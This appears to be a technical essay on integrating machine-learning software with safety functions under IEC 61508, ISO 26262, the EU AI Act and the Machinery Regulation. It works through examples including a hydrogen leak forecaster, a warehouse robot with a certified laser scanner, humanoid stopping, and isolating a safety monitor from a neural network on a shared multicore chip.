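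Flehmig and colleagues also consider whether a forecaster could become "proven in use", a concept from conventional software that relies on documented operating experience and requires evidence about the conditions of use, the failure history, and the effect of any differences between past and future use. They propose that the training data define the permitted conditions, with the input guard and the monitor enforcing them. This sets a clear boundary, but 26 tests in one channel are a poor substitute for a record of use on ships. They accept that test results cannot replace operating evidence, and that models trained on data cannot reach the low failure rates that safety functions need.

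### Whether the forecaster belongs at level D

Flehmig and colleagues classify the forecaster as level D because the shutdown is independent of it and the operator makes all the decisions. They present this as their interpretation of TR 5469. The classification is useful to them because level D does not require them to settle the technology class of either model, and the models could keep learning in service.

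The forecaster and the shutdown use the same sensors. The claim of independence holds if the copied readings travel over a one-way link, but Flehmig and colleagues do not specify the link. Sharing sensors is less serious here than on the heated vessel, because a forecaster cannot cause a leak. An owner still could not count the forecast as extra protection against a leak that the sensors do not detect.

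The forecaster's purpose is a bigger problem for the claim. A shutdown is costly and disrupts the transfer, so Flehmig and colleagues want operators to act early enough to avoid it. Software that helps them do this reduces the number of demands on the shutdown, and ISO/IEC gives a change in the demand rate as its example for level C.

Fewer demands on the shutdown would normally be welcome, but whether the forecaster reduces them depends on how operators use it. As an invented example, suppose one leak a year would reach 4% hydrogen if nobody intervened, and the shutdown has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.001.

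| What operators do | Demands on the shutdown per year | Leaks per year that the shutdown fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the sensor readings and stop 9 leaks in 10 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Use the forecast as well and stop 98 in 100 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| Rely on the forecast, which misses 3 in 10 | 0.3 | 0.0003 |
| Never act before 4% | 1 | 0.001 |

In the third row, operators have stopped paying attention to the raw readings because the forecast is usually right. The risk is then three times as high as without a forecaster, and the missed leaks are likely to be the large ones. This could happen gradually, much as supervisors at Buncefield came to use high-level alarms for routine filling.

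Flehmig and colleagues recommend training operators to interpret the uncertainty, and advise them to take preventive action when in doubt. They argue that this adds no risk because the shutdown remains in place. That is broadly true of an unnecessary action, but the forecast adds risk when an operator who would have stopped the transfer at 2% carries on because the map shows the concentration levelling off at 3%. Keeping the display advisory does not prevent this, since the forecast still influences the operator's decision.

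The recommended actions can also make the forecast unreliable. According to the paper, fans and other active measures would be new inputs that the present model cannot handle. Once the operator starts a fan, the map no longer describes the compartment. Slowing the transfer may change the leak rate, whose value the software has already fixed. A fan could also dilute the gas around the sensors while a pocket elsewhere stays flammable, which would affect the shutdown. The shutdown's designers would have to check the sensor positions with the fans running.

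According to the IEC draft of the third edition, a person can be part of a safety-related system. If the owner's risk analysis relies on operators to press the manual shutdown button, the forecast informs a decision within a safety function and would be closer to level A2 than to level C or D.

There is still a reasonable case for level D. The forecaster cannot cause leaks, so the last row of the table is an upper limit on the demand rate as long as the number of leaks stays the same. An owner who designs the shutdown for that row, and takes no credit for the operators' actions, does not need to know how they respond to the forecast. If the owner tolerates 0.0001 unstopped leaks a year, the first row requires a PFD of 0.001, which is SIL 2, and the last row requires 0.0001, which is SIL 3. Claiming level D would therefore raise the required SIL by one in this example. It would also require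 a one-way link and a check that the fans do not distort the sensor readings.

Flehmig and colleagues have not yet done this analysis, and call their design a starting point for an iterative risk assessment. As published, the forecaster fits level C better, but that need not rule it out. It is a plausible candidate for class II because the Gaussian process has only 12 terms, which engineers can inspect before use, and outputs an estimate of its own uncertainty. The case is harder to make for the neural networks that estimate the leak rate. At level C the models would also have to stop learning once in service, and the updating component that Flehmig and colleagues left for later would need a fresh review for each new version.

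### The third edition and ISO/IEC TS 22440

The committee draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 uses the technology classes from TR 5469 to define which AI software it covers. According to the scope clause that IEC circulated in 2025, Part 1 applies to class I software, and to class II software together with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. The clause does not provide for class III software. A note allows the SIL concept to be applied to hardware that runs software of any class, so a computer running a class III network could have a SIL even though the network could not.

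The scope statement published for the draft of Part 3, on software, is less clear. It mentions all three classes but appears to be missing the words that would explain what happens to classes II and III. The draft's foreword limits the requirements on AI to references to external guidance (IEC, 2025), so engineers will not find methods for developing a neural network in the third edition. The wording may have changed again before the final vote in November 2026.

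The scope clause in Part 1 refers to technology classes, not usage levels, and concerns systems that carry out safety functions. A controller not designated as safety-related is outside those systems, whatever its class, and the gap at level C is not a prohibition under the draft. The owner would still have to justify not designating the controller, as under the 2010 edition.

TS 22440, which a joint ISO/IEC working group of AI and functional safety experts is developing, could change this. It will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples, and its scope includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, as on the heated vessel. TR 5469 only gave an example classification, but Part 1 of TS 22440 will contain requirements. If those include a version of the table, owners will no longer be able to argue that it is only informative, and will have to show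 that their level C controllers are class II.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is not finished. The comment period on the committee draft of its volume of examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026, and in October Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development. If TS 22440 comes out after the third edition of IEC 61508 and the final scope clause matches the draft, designers of class II safety functions will have to wait for the additional requirements before they can claim compliance.

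## Mobile and humanoid robots with learned navigation and a certified stop

The hydrogen forecaster only advises an operator, but learned software in a warehouse can drive a machine directly. Suppose a trained network chooses the route and speed of a robot that carries crates, and a safety laser scanner stops the robot if a person comes too close. The network is part of the control system, while the scanner is part of the safety-related system and is certified to the SIL that the risk analysis requires.

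### From the scanner to the brake

The scanner sits on the front of the robot, typically about 20 cm above the floor, and sweeps a beam across the area ahead. The designer defines a protective field within that area. When something enters the field, the scanner switches off two output signals, so a short circuit in one wire cannot hide the detection. A safety controller, separate from the navigation computer, reads both signals and cuts the power to the drive motors and the brakes. Springs apply the brakes unless electric current holds them off, so a power failure also stops the robot.

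The navigation computer sends speed and steering requests to the motor drives. It has no connection to the brake supply and cannot change the protective field. If the navigation network requests full speed while someone stands in the field, the motors have no power and the brakes stay on. The network can still make the robot more cautious than the scanner requires, for example by slowing early or taking an empty aisle.

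Some robots use their motors to slow down before the brakes close. The calculated stopping distance depends on the part of the motor drive that does this, so that part belongs to the safety function and needs the same integrity as the rest of it.

In a busy warehouse, people enter the scanner's field many times a day, so the scanner works in high-demand mode. A network that often routes the robot through crowded aisles creates more demands, but this barely changes the risk from a failed scanner, because the robot would soon meet a person anyway. The greater concern is that the network might put the robot in a situation the scanner's designer did not plan for.

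### The stopping distance

A robot travelling at speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration a, needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/2a.

The reaction time covers the scanner, the safety controller and the brakes. With t = 0.3 s, the results are:

| Speed | Deceleration | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Speed on reaching a person 1.2 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
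| 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s² | 0.45 m | 0.75 m | 1.20 m | 0 |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s² | 0.60 m | 1.33 m | 1.93 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s² | 0.45 m | 1.13 m | 1.58 m | 0.9 m/s |

Suppose the designer chose a field of 1.2 m for the first row. If the network commands 2.0 m/s, the robot hits the person at almost 1.5 m/s, the full speed the designer had planned for. The scanner detects the person on time and the brakes work normally, so no failure rate covers this accident. The same kind of error occurred with the heated vessel, where the network heated the liquid faster than the trip's designer had expected.

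These distances are also minimums, to which the designer has to add allowances for the scanner's measuring error, worn brakes and the person's movement. The robot in the first row takes 1.3 s to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 2.1 m in that time.

The safety controller needs its own wheel sensors and must cut the power when the robot exceeds 1.5 m/s. A speed limit in the navigation software would not solve the problem, just as a software limit on the heater's power did not solve it for the vessel. If the robot is accelerating at 1 m/s² when it passes 1.5 m/s, it still reaches 1.8 m/s before the brakes act and needs 1.58 m to stop, so a careful designer would size the field for that distance.

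Alternatively, the scanner can switch to a longer field at higher speeds. The switch must depend on the speed the safety controller measures, not the speed the network commands. If the navigation computer selected the field, it would perform part of the safety function.

### Assumptions that the controller can break

Speed is only one such assumption. Every assumption of the safety function that the controller can break needs separate enforcement, outside the controller. For the warehouse robot, the list might look like this:

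| Assumption behind the field | How learned navigation could break it | Separate enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stays below 1.5 m/s | It commands 2.0 m/s | Speed monitoring in the safety controller, or gearing that makes 2.0 m/s impossible |
| The robot moves towards the field | It turns sharply, and a rear corner swings into somebody | Scanners that cover all sides, with fields switched by a safety-rated steering sensor |
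| The brakes achieve 1.5 m/s² | It takes a heavy load down a ramp | A load sensor that blocks the drive, or a field sized for the worst load and slope |
| The load stays within the robot's outline | It collects a long pipe | A size check at the loading station |
| The field is active wherever people walk | It mistakes an aisle for a docking station, where the field is smaller | Position markers that the safety controller reads itself |

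As with the vessel's heater, the analysis does not depend on the network, so the list remains valid after retraining as long as the robot, its loads and the building stay the same.

Separate enforcement costs money because most rows need another sensor. The designer can avoid some of these sensors by assuming the worst case. If a robot moving at 2.0 m/s is assumed to brake at only 1.0 m/s², it needs a field of 2.6 m, more than twice the original. But a robot with a field that long will stop for people who are in no danger, and staff who find this a nuisance may try to defeat the scanner.

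### Hazards that the scanner misses

The scanner detects only what crosses its beam, which includes a person's legs but may not include a raised fork or a shelf at head height. It also does not protect someone whose head or arm is in the path of a load that sticks out above the scanner. A horizontal beam does not detect the edge of a loading dock, so the robot can drive off it onto people below.

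The robot may also be carrying something dangerous. Stopping 10 cm from a person is not enough if a blade projects 30 cm from the crate the robot is carrying. If it is carrying an open container of hot liquid or acid, hard braking may itself cause the injury.

Conventional measures exist for most of these hazards, such as a downward-facing sensor, a physical barrier at the dock, or rules on what the robot may carry. An owner could instead rely on the network's cameras, which cover the whole scene and may well prevent accidents. But if the owner needs them to reduce the risk of a fall from the dock to a tolerable level, recognising the edge is a safety function, and the network needs a SIL for it.

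### A monitor that takes the full SIL

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes the general arrangement for a function that already has a SIL, or its automotive equivalent, an ASIL, and that a developer wants to build with machine learning. An independent monitor checks for dangerous behaviour and either stops the learned software or substitutes a safe output. If the monitor and the learned software are sufficiently independent, the software counts as non-safety and the monitor takes on the function's entire original SIL.

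To show independence, engineers have to analyse both common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which a fault in one part spreads to the other. On the robot, a shared battery could be a common cause. If its voltage sags, the scanner should fail in a way that stops the robot.

Morikawa and Matsubara compare this arrangement with four alternatives, scoring each for development work, hardware cost, difficulty and work after retraining. A lower total is better:

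| Approach | Score | Work after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Independent monitor | 7 | repeat the integration test |
| Three or more diverse learned components | 11 | test components and integration again |
| Assessed learning process | 7 | reassess the process |
| Measured dangerous failure rate | 5 | measure again |
| Proven in use | 5 | retraining not allowed |

The scores are rough judgements, and the monitor does not have the best total. Morikawa and Matsubara still consider it the most applicable in practice. It loses points mainly because it needs extra hardware, but it requires the least work after retraining, which matters when a robot's owner keeps changing the warehouse layout.

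Showing that a network meets SIL 3 by measuring its failure rate would take a very large number of trials. Their formula requires the probability of a safe output to exceed 1 − L/D, where L is the permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of demands per hour. For SIL 3 they give a minimum of 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which allows one dangerous output in 40 million. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 120 million independent trials without an error. A developer who used a network to detect people at SIL 3 would have to repeat these trials after every retraining, but the developer of a learned route planner behind a scanner would not need them.

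Morikawa and Matsubara suggest that the monitor could check the learned component's output or the feedback from the actuator. The scanner instead detects people directly, so it works regardless of the network's output. This is possible because a simple sensor can detect the dangerous condition, a person within 1.2 m. A car at motorway speed needs to detect a pedestrian much further away and distinguish a pedestrian from a signpost. No simple sensor does that reliably, so a monitor for a car's learned perception often has to use the network's own output.

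### FAME and a monitor of lower integrity

Yang and Wang (2025) propose such a monitor in *Taming Silent Failures*. Their framework, FAME, turns safety requirements into formal rules about signals over time, then generates a small program that checks the rules while the car is driving. They tested it in a driving simulator with YOLOv4, a neural network that detects objects in camera images. The rule required anything classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres to be detected with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

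In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke the safety requirement 31 times without any sign of trouble. The monitor caught 29 of these failures and missed 2, a probability of failure of about 0.06. With so few failures, the true figure could be from about 0.01 to 0.21.

In both missed cases, the network classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that the network must not label a pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it stores the pedestrians' positions. A car on the road would need a second, independent way of recognising pedestrians.

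Yang and Wang also suggest how to certify the arrangement under ISO 26262, the automotive standard derived from IEC 61508. Its integrity levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding. They would pair the learned component, which performs an ASIL D function, with a monitor verified to a lower level such as ASIL B, which they call ASIL decomposition. They do not state what level the learned component would then have to meet.

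ISO 26262 gives the answer in its rules on decomposition. Designers may divide an ASIL D requirement between two independent elements only in these combinations, where QM means ordinary quality management with no safety level:

| Monitor | Learned component |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | QM |
| ASIL C | ASIL A |
| ASIL B | ASIL B |
| ASIL A | ASIL C |

Morikawa and Matsubara describe the arrangement in the top row. With an ASIL B monitor, the neural network would also have to meet ASIL B. Each element must also be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself. A monitor that reads only the network's output would have difficulty doing this, because it cannot find a pedestrian the network never detected.

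ISO 26262 sets targets for diagnostic coverage, the proportion of dangerous failures that a check detects. For single hardware faults, the targets are at least 90% at ASIL B and 99% at ASIL D. These targets are for random hardware faults, but a neural network's mistakes are systematic, so Yang and Wang could not justify the monitor's 93.5% by citing the ASIL B target. For example, the network and the monitor will probably both miss the next pedestrian who looks like a statue.

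FAME could still make a car safer. It used less than 0.1% of the network's processor time and caught most of the failures in the test. But its developers would need evidence of integrity for the neural network, whereas the warehouse robot's scanner makes such evidence unnecessary.

### Humanoids and other machines that fall when they stop

Cutting the power makes a four-wheeled robot safe because it can stand still without help. A humanoid needs its motors to stay upright. As a rough model, treat it as a uniform rod 1.7 metres tall that tips over from a lean of 5 degrees. It reaches the floor in about 1.2 seconds, and its head lands at

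√(3gh) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 m/s.

A real robot has friction in its joints and may crumple instead, so it could land more slowly. But the certified stop still endangers anyone within 1.7 metres.

One solution is to cut the power only when nobody is within reach of the falling robot. If the humanoid walks at 1 m/s and the system reacts in 0.3 s, the fall can reach 2 metres from where the robot was when the sensor detected somebody, plus any last step or slide. A fence with an interlocked gate beyond this distance lets the owner keep the usual arrangement, in which learned software controls the robot and a separate conventional system cuts the power. However, the fence also removes much of the reason for buying a humanoid, which is to have it work among people in places built for them.

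The other solution is a controlled stop, in which the robot stays powered while it crouches or sits down, and only then switches off. The software that keeps the robot balanced during the stop is therefore part of the safety function. Developers commonly train this software by reinforcement learning, which puts machine learning back into the safety-related system, where the separation was meant to prevent its use. An independent monitor can detect that the robot is tipping over, but it has no safe output to substitute unless it contains a second balance controller.

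Mechanical design might give the robot a safe state that needs no learned software, for example through joints that lock or fold slowly without power, or through a wide wheeled base. These changes would make the robot heavier or less agile.

Existing standards give little guidance on mobile robots that balance actively. IEEE (2025) reports that most robot standards assume fixed or statically stable machines. According to MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a summary of the proposal for a new standard, ISO 3691-4 on driverless industrial trucks excludes actively balancing robots, ISO 10218 on industrial robots omits the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings. Industry was already using actively balancing robots when the proposal was written.

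ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, whether they move on legs, wheels or anything else, and the document has reached the committee draft stage. Novanta, which takes part in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028. The European adoption began in January 2026, according to the German standards body DIN's entry, *prEN ISO 25785-1*. The planned scope excludes loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal and acids, so a humanoid that carries them will need a separate analysis.

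The draft's scope describes the machines it covers but not which stopping methods the committee will accept. Until ISO publishes the standard, a manufacturer has to justify its choice with its own risk assessment, and a fence is much easier to justify than a trained balance controller.

### ISO/TR 22100-5 and the Machinery Regulation

In 2021, ISO published ISO/TR 22100-5, a technical report on machine learning for machines in general. It explains how to include machine learning in the risk assessment required by ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine safety. The report covers only machine learning designed to act within specified limits, not applications that can exceed them with unpredictable effects. It also does not address AI in safety systems, such as safety-related sensors.

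The warehouse robot fits this scope if the speed monitoring and the scanner keep the network within its limits. The report does not help a manufacturer that wants to replace the scanner with a neural network.

European law gives manufacturers another reason to keep learned software out of the safety function. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. Part A of its Annex I includes safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, as well as machines with such systems built in. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU country, must assess these products. Conventional devices that detect people, such as laser scanners, are in Part B, and manufacturers may assess these themselves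 if they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards.

The compulsory assessment in Part A therefore applies to a robot maker who relies on a trained network to detect people, but not to one who buys a certified scanner and uses machine learning only for navigation.

It is less clear whether a network that stops learning before sale is "self-evolving". The term ordinarily suggests software that keeps changing in use. Cristal Standards (2025), a trade blog, argues that it also covers behaviour learned during training. If so, freezing the network would not take it out of Part A, and manufacturers would have a stronger incentive to keep learned software outside the safety function.

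The regulation still addresses the navigation software. Annex III, as quoted by the machine safety consultancy IBF Solutions, requires the risk assessment to include foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of self-evolving behaviour. It also requires that control systems with such behaviour do not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. The warehouse robot's maker would have to consider what a later version of the network might do, which amounts to checking the table of assumptions above.

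### The AI Act's definition of a safety component

The EU's AI Act has its own definition of a safety component, and it is broader than the one in IEC 61508. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it with effect from 27 July 2026. A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or to property.
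- Its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of people or property.

A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation, convenience and similar purposes. Article 6(1b) overrides this exclusion for AI whose failure "would endanger health and safety", so a manufacturer cannot take a learned navigation controller out of the definition just by describing it as a way to save time or energy.

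So the definition can still cover a controller outside the safety function, depending on whether regulators judge the controller's failure with or without the protection around it. IEC 61508 starts with the risk before any protection. On that basis the navigation network is a safety component, since a robot without a scanner could run somebody over. If regulators consider the finished robot, a network that cannot defeat the scanner does not endanger anyone merely by choosing a bad route.

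The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) support both readings. They treat AI as a safety component if it controls or influences a hazardous process and may "create or amplify risks" when it fails, which describes almost any controller that places demands on a trip. They also classify a lane assistance system as a possible safety component because it might steer into a collision, without considering what else might prevent the crash.

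On the other hand, the Commission requires more than a theoretical possibility of failure, and the danger must be assessed in the context of the product. In one of its examples, AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance is a safety component if the product is designed so that a failure could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. This condition about the design would make little sense if protective devices did not count, so an appliance with an independent cut-out that reliably prevents all three would have a good argument for staying outside the definition.

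The second reading fits the amended law better, because Article 6(1b) refers to failures that "would" endanger people, while the draft guidelines often refer to failures that "could". But the manufacturer would need to show that the protection is independent and that the controller cannot violate the assumptions the protection relies on. The robot that can reach 2.0 m/s with a 1.2 m field does not meet these conditions, and its navigation network is a safety component on either reading.

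The Commission's draft guidelines do not settle the matter. The Commission published them on 19 May, before the amendment, and they quote the old definition. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, note that the guidelines create no new obligations. *Draft high-risk guidelines*, in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

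Most of the AI Act's obligations apply to high-risk systems, and a safety component is high-risk only if its product requires a third-party conformity assessment under other EU law. An ordinary warehouse robot is not on the Machinery Regulation's list, and its navigation network does not ensure a safety function in that regulation's sense. The network would therefore probably not be high-risk even if it met the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The answer could differ for a learned heater controller sold as part of a pressure vessel, because pressure equipment has its own directive and assessment rules.

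If a humanoid relies on a trained network to sit down safely, the network helps carry out the protective stop, so it would probably fall under Part A of the Machinery Regulation and count as high-risk. The detailed requirements for machinery will come through amendments to the Machinery Regulation instead of directly from the AI Act. The Commission must adopt them in time to apply by 2 August 2028, around when ISO 25785-1 is due.

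## A neural network and a safety function on one computer

The warehouse robot's speed monitor, a small certified program, runs on a safety controller separate from the navigation computer. The manufacturer could save a circuit board, some wiring and some space by running the monitor and the navigation network on one chip with several processor cores. The network would use the chip's graphics processor (GPU), and the monitor would use one of the cores. Suppose the monitor has to meet SIL 2. Every 10 ms it reads the wheel sensors and cuts the motor power if the robot is moving faster than 1.5 m/s. With nothing else running on the chip, this takes 2 ms.

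On a shared chip, a fault in the navigation software might overwrite the monitor's speed limit. The network might also use so much memory bandwidth that the monitor finishes late.

### The default rule in IEC 61508-3

Part 3 of the standard applies the same rule to software that Part 2 applies to equipment. Developers must treat software with both safety and non-safety functions as entirely safety-related unless the design shows adequate independence between the functions. If its safety functions have different SILs, they must treat all of the software as having the highest SIL, with the same exception. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), a guide for assessors, covers these requirements under clauses 7.4.2.5 to 7.4.2.10.

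If the robot's manufacturer merged the two computers without showing independence, the navigation network would therefore have to meet SIL 2 as well.

Programs that share a computer must be independent in space, meaning one cannot change another's data, and in time, meaning one cannot make another late. The 61508 Association tells assessors to look for separation of memory, processor time, inputs and outputs, and the data structures the operating system sets aside in advance. Developers must document either complete independence or how they control any violation of it. The second option is important on modern chips, where complete independence in time is hard to achieve.

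Annex F of Part 3 is titled "Techniques for achieving non-interference between software elements on a single computer" and is informative, according to the contents list from CEI (2011), the Italian standards committee. Developers may therefore use other techniques, but they still have to satisfy the clauses.

Larrucea Ortube, in a dissertation at the University of Siegen, points out that the annex's measures suit computers in which two components cannot use the same resource at the same time. Because components on a multicore chip can do this, developers need additional measures for such chips.

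### Memory protection and processor time

Memory protection hardware checks every address a program tries to use against a table of permitted addresses. If the navigation software tries to write to the monitor's speed limit, the hardware blocks it. This prevents the navigation software from corrupting the monitor's memory but not from delaying the monitor, and the protection is only as reliable as the software that fills in the table.

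Linux, the usual operating system for neural networks, protects that table poorly. The chip maker NVIDIA (2025) warns that code running in the Linux kernel can write to the memory of every process and to the controls of connected devices. A faulty driver in the kernel could therefore change the speed limit, even though an ordinary program could not. A GPU can also write to memory without going through the processor cores, so it needs its own protection unit.

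Many robots lack even basic boundaries between software functions. According to *Jiao* (2026), a paper on isolation in robots, conventional systems built on the software framework ROS run motor control, perception and user interfaces in shared memory spaces.

Processor time needs separate protection. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026) describes a test of a neural network that had to produce a result every millisecond. With four busy processes on the same core, it missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines. Real-time priority, which makes the operating system run one program ahead of the others, solved the problem. A speed monitor with ordinary priority would be just as vulnerable to delays from other programs.

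A high-priority program that gets stuck in a loop can keep the core indefinitely, so designers can also give each program a time budget, after which the operating system suspends it. Giving the monitor its own core is simpler, but the monitor may still share an operating system kernel, drivers and memory with everything else. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) reports that heavy disk and memory activity on other cores still affected the timing of a program that launches GPU work, even though that program had an isolated core.

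A hypervisor is a layer of software beneath the operating systems that divides the computer into partitions, so the network and the monitor need not share a kernel. *Jiao* describes a strict kind that assigns cores, memory and devices once, at start-up. Linux and the navigation network would run in one partition, and the speed monitor in another under a small real-time operating system. A fault in the Linux kernel could not reach the monitor's memory, because the hypervisor keeps a second table of permitted addresses that Linux cannot change. But the partitions would still share the cache and the main memory.

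### Shared caches and memory bandwidth

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. If several cores share a cache, a program on one core can push out data that a program on another core needs, and the second program then has to fetch it again from the slower main memory. Designers can prevent this by reserving part of the cache for each program.

Early research treated the remaining delays as a security problem. *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore* (2019) analysed how one program could block a shared cache for others. In *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2020), Bechtel and Yun slowed a victim program by up to 56 times. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) reports a slowdown of up to 10 times on a victim that had its own core and its own part of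 the cache. Both programs were using the same bank, a section of the cache, and the attacker flooded it with requests. The slowdown disappeared when the two programs used different banks.

Those programs were designed to cause as much disruption as possible. *Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) measured the effect of an ordinary language model. The test ran on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small computer whose processor cores and GPU share one memory. While the model generated text on the GPU, the cores ran four tasks typical of a robot, including mapping obstacles and estimating distances from two cameras. The tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long as they did alone. On a server whose GPU had its own memory, the same test showed no slowdown.

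The difference arises because the model moves more data than the robot tasks. An 8-billion-parameter model moves 15.2 GB to generate one token (a short piece of text), while each robot task moves at most 1.6 GB per cycle. Moving 15.2 GB takes 56 ms even at the memory's rated speed of 273 GB/s, so the model keeps the memory busy almost continuously.

The speed monitor takes 2 ms when it runs alone and has a deadline of 10 ms, so a slowdown of more than fivefold makes it miss the deadline. The table applies the measured slowdowns to the monitor.

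| Cause | Measured by | Slowdown | Time the monitor would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model on the GPU | Zhang and Ma | 1.7 to 2.5 times | 3.4 to 5 ms |
| Attack on one cache bank | study reported in *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* | up to 10 times | up to 20 ms |
| Attack on cache and memory | Bechtel and Yun | up to 56 times | up to 112 ms |

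At 1.5 m/s the robot travels 1.5 cm in 10 ms and 17 cm in 112 ms. The designer's 1.2 m protective field has no margin for the extra 15 cm.

A real speed monitor might be delayed less than the table suggests. It needs very little data, and if everything fits in its core's private cache, it hardly has to compete for the shared memory. But the table shows the worst delays the researchers observed, and a safety argument needs a limit that the delay cannot exceed. The 2.5-times slowdown with the language model is comfortably below five, but nobody has shown that the slowdown would stay below five with a different model or with two models running together.

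### Limiting the network's use of memory

Some hypervisors can reserve memory bandwidth. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design in which a neural network and a safety monitor run in separate partitions, and the hypervisor reserves cache space and bandwidth to reduce interference between the partitions.

This requires a chip that can measure and limit the traffic. Zhang and Ma found neither feature on the DGX Spark. They also tried confining the language model to a sixth of the GPU's processing units, but this did little to help the robot tasks. When they instead paused the model whenever a robot task ran, the robot tasks missed 84.8% of their deadlines. The deadlines were 45 to 70 ms, and the standard software could pause the model only after a complete pass, which took 69 ms or more.

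Zhang and Ma's own scheduler, Ripple, divides each pass through the network into groups of layers. It calculates how much memory traffic there can be while each robot task still meets its deadline, and releases only as many layers as fit within that limit. This kept missed deadlines within a target of 2%.

Having 2% of results arrive late would be far too many for the speed monitor. It runs 100 times a second, so about two results a second would be late. Even if the robot stopped only after two late results in a row, it would stop about every 25 seconds, assuming late results were independent of each other.

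A cruder method is to suspend the disruptive program. In an experiment in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (2026), a program that wrote continuously to memory made another task take up to twice its 30 ms deadline. A monitor on another core then froze the disruptive program whenever it used more than 30% of the processor time, and the task ran almost as if it were alone. However, the monitor checked only every 50 ms, so a sudden burst of memory traffic could make the task miss its deadline before the monitor detected it.

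Sharing the GPU adds another source of delay. If the robot's maker also ran part of a safety function on the GPU, dividing the processing units between that function and the neural network would not fully separate them. *PairSight* (2026) reports tests in which pairs of neural networks ran on separate parts of one GPU. Operations that did mostly arithmetic kept nearly their normal speed, but some that used a lot of memory took more than twice as long, depending on what ran beside them.

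### Checked messages and watchdogs

The navigation network needs the robot's speed as an input, and the speed monitor already has it. The monitor can write the speed to a block of memory that the network can read but not change. The network then cannot corrupt the monitor through this exchange, although a false sensor reading would cause errors in both, as on the heated vessel.

The exchange also must not make the monitor wait. A lock could keep each program from reading the block while the other is using it, but if the navigation software crashes while holding the lock, the monitor can never acquire it. The monitor should therefore write without needing a lock. Hypervisors leave such choices to the developers. According to *Jiao*, the Jailhouse hypervisor provides shared memory and a signal to announce new data, but the software in the partitions has to define what the messages mean.

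Messages from the navigation software to the monitor need checks. Suppose the monitor lowers the robot's speed limit when the navigation software reports a fragile load. The 61508 Association asks assessors to consider messages that are lost, inserted, delayed, corrupted or out of order, and ordinary messages that the receiver mistakes for safety messages. Sequence numbers, time limits, sender identities and checksums catch most of these errors. They show that a message arrived intact and on time, but not that the load is fragile. The monitor can safely accept requests to lower the limit, because the worst result is a slow robot, but it should ignore any request to raise it.

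A watchdog is a timer that cuts the motor power unless the monitor resets it in time. A late result therefore stops the motor, which is one way to control a violation of independence. The watchdog should have its own clock, because a fault in the chip's clock could slow the monitor and an internal timer equally. The monitor should reset the watchdog only after finishing its calculation. If a separate routine resets it every 10 ms, the watchdog will not cut the power even when the monitor has crashed.

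With a good watchdog, interference with the robot's timing is mainly a nuisance. But if the robot stops several times an hour for no visible reason, its owner is under pressure to lengthen the time limit, and each extra 100 ms adds 15 cm to the stopping distance. Interference is harder to handle in a humanoid that falls when it loses power, because its balance software has to finish on time even during the stop. A watchdog also doesn't detect wrong results that arrive on time.

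### The software that has to be certified

Anything that keeps the network away from the speed monitor is itself part of the safety argument. On the robot, the following would have to meet SIL 2 along with the monitor:

- the hypervisor, and the start-up code that sets its memory tables
- any driver that both partitions use
- any bandwidth limit that the timing calculation relies on
- the checks on incoming messages
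- the watchdog

Linux and the navigation network can stay outside the safety-related system, provided that the hypervisor controls the unit that limits which memory the GPU can access. If Linux controls that unit, a fault in Linux could give the GPU access to the monitor's data.

Certifying a hypervisor takes a lot of work. ELISA's *Functional safety with Xen, Zephyr and Linux for avionics, automotive and industrial* (2026), a presentation from an open-source safety project, outlines what this involves for the hypervisor Xen. Developers write requirements for software that already exists, state the assumptions that users must respect, test each requirement and its boundary values, inject faults, and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. ELISA says the big question is how to keep Xen certifiable as its volunteers and companies continue to change it.

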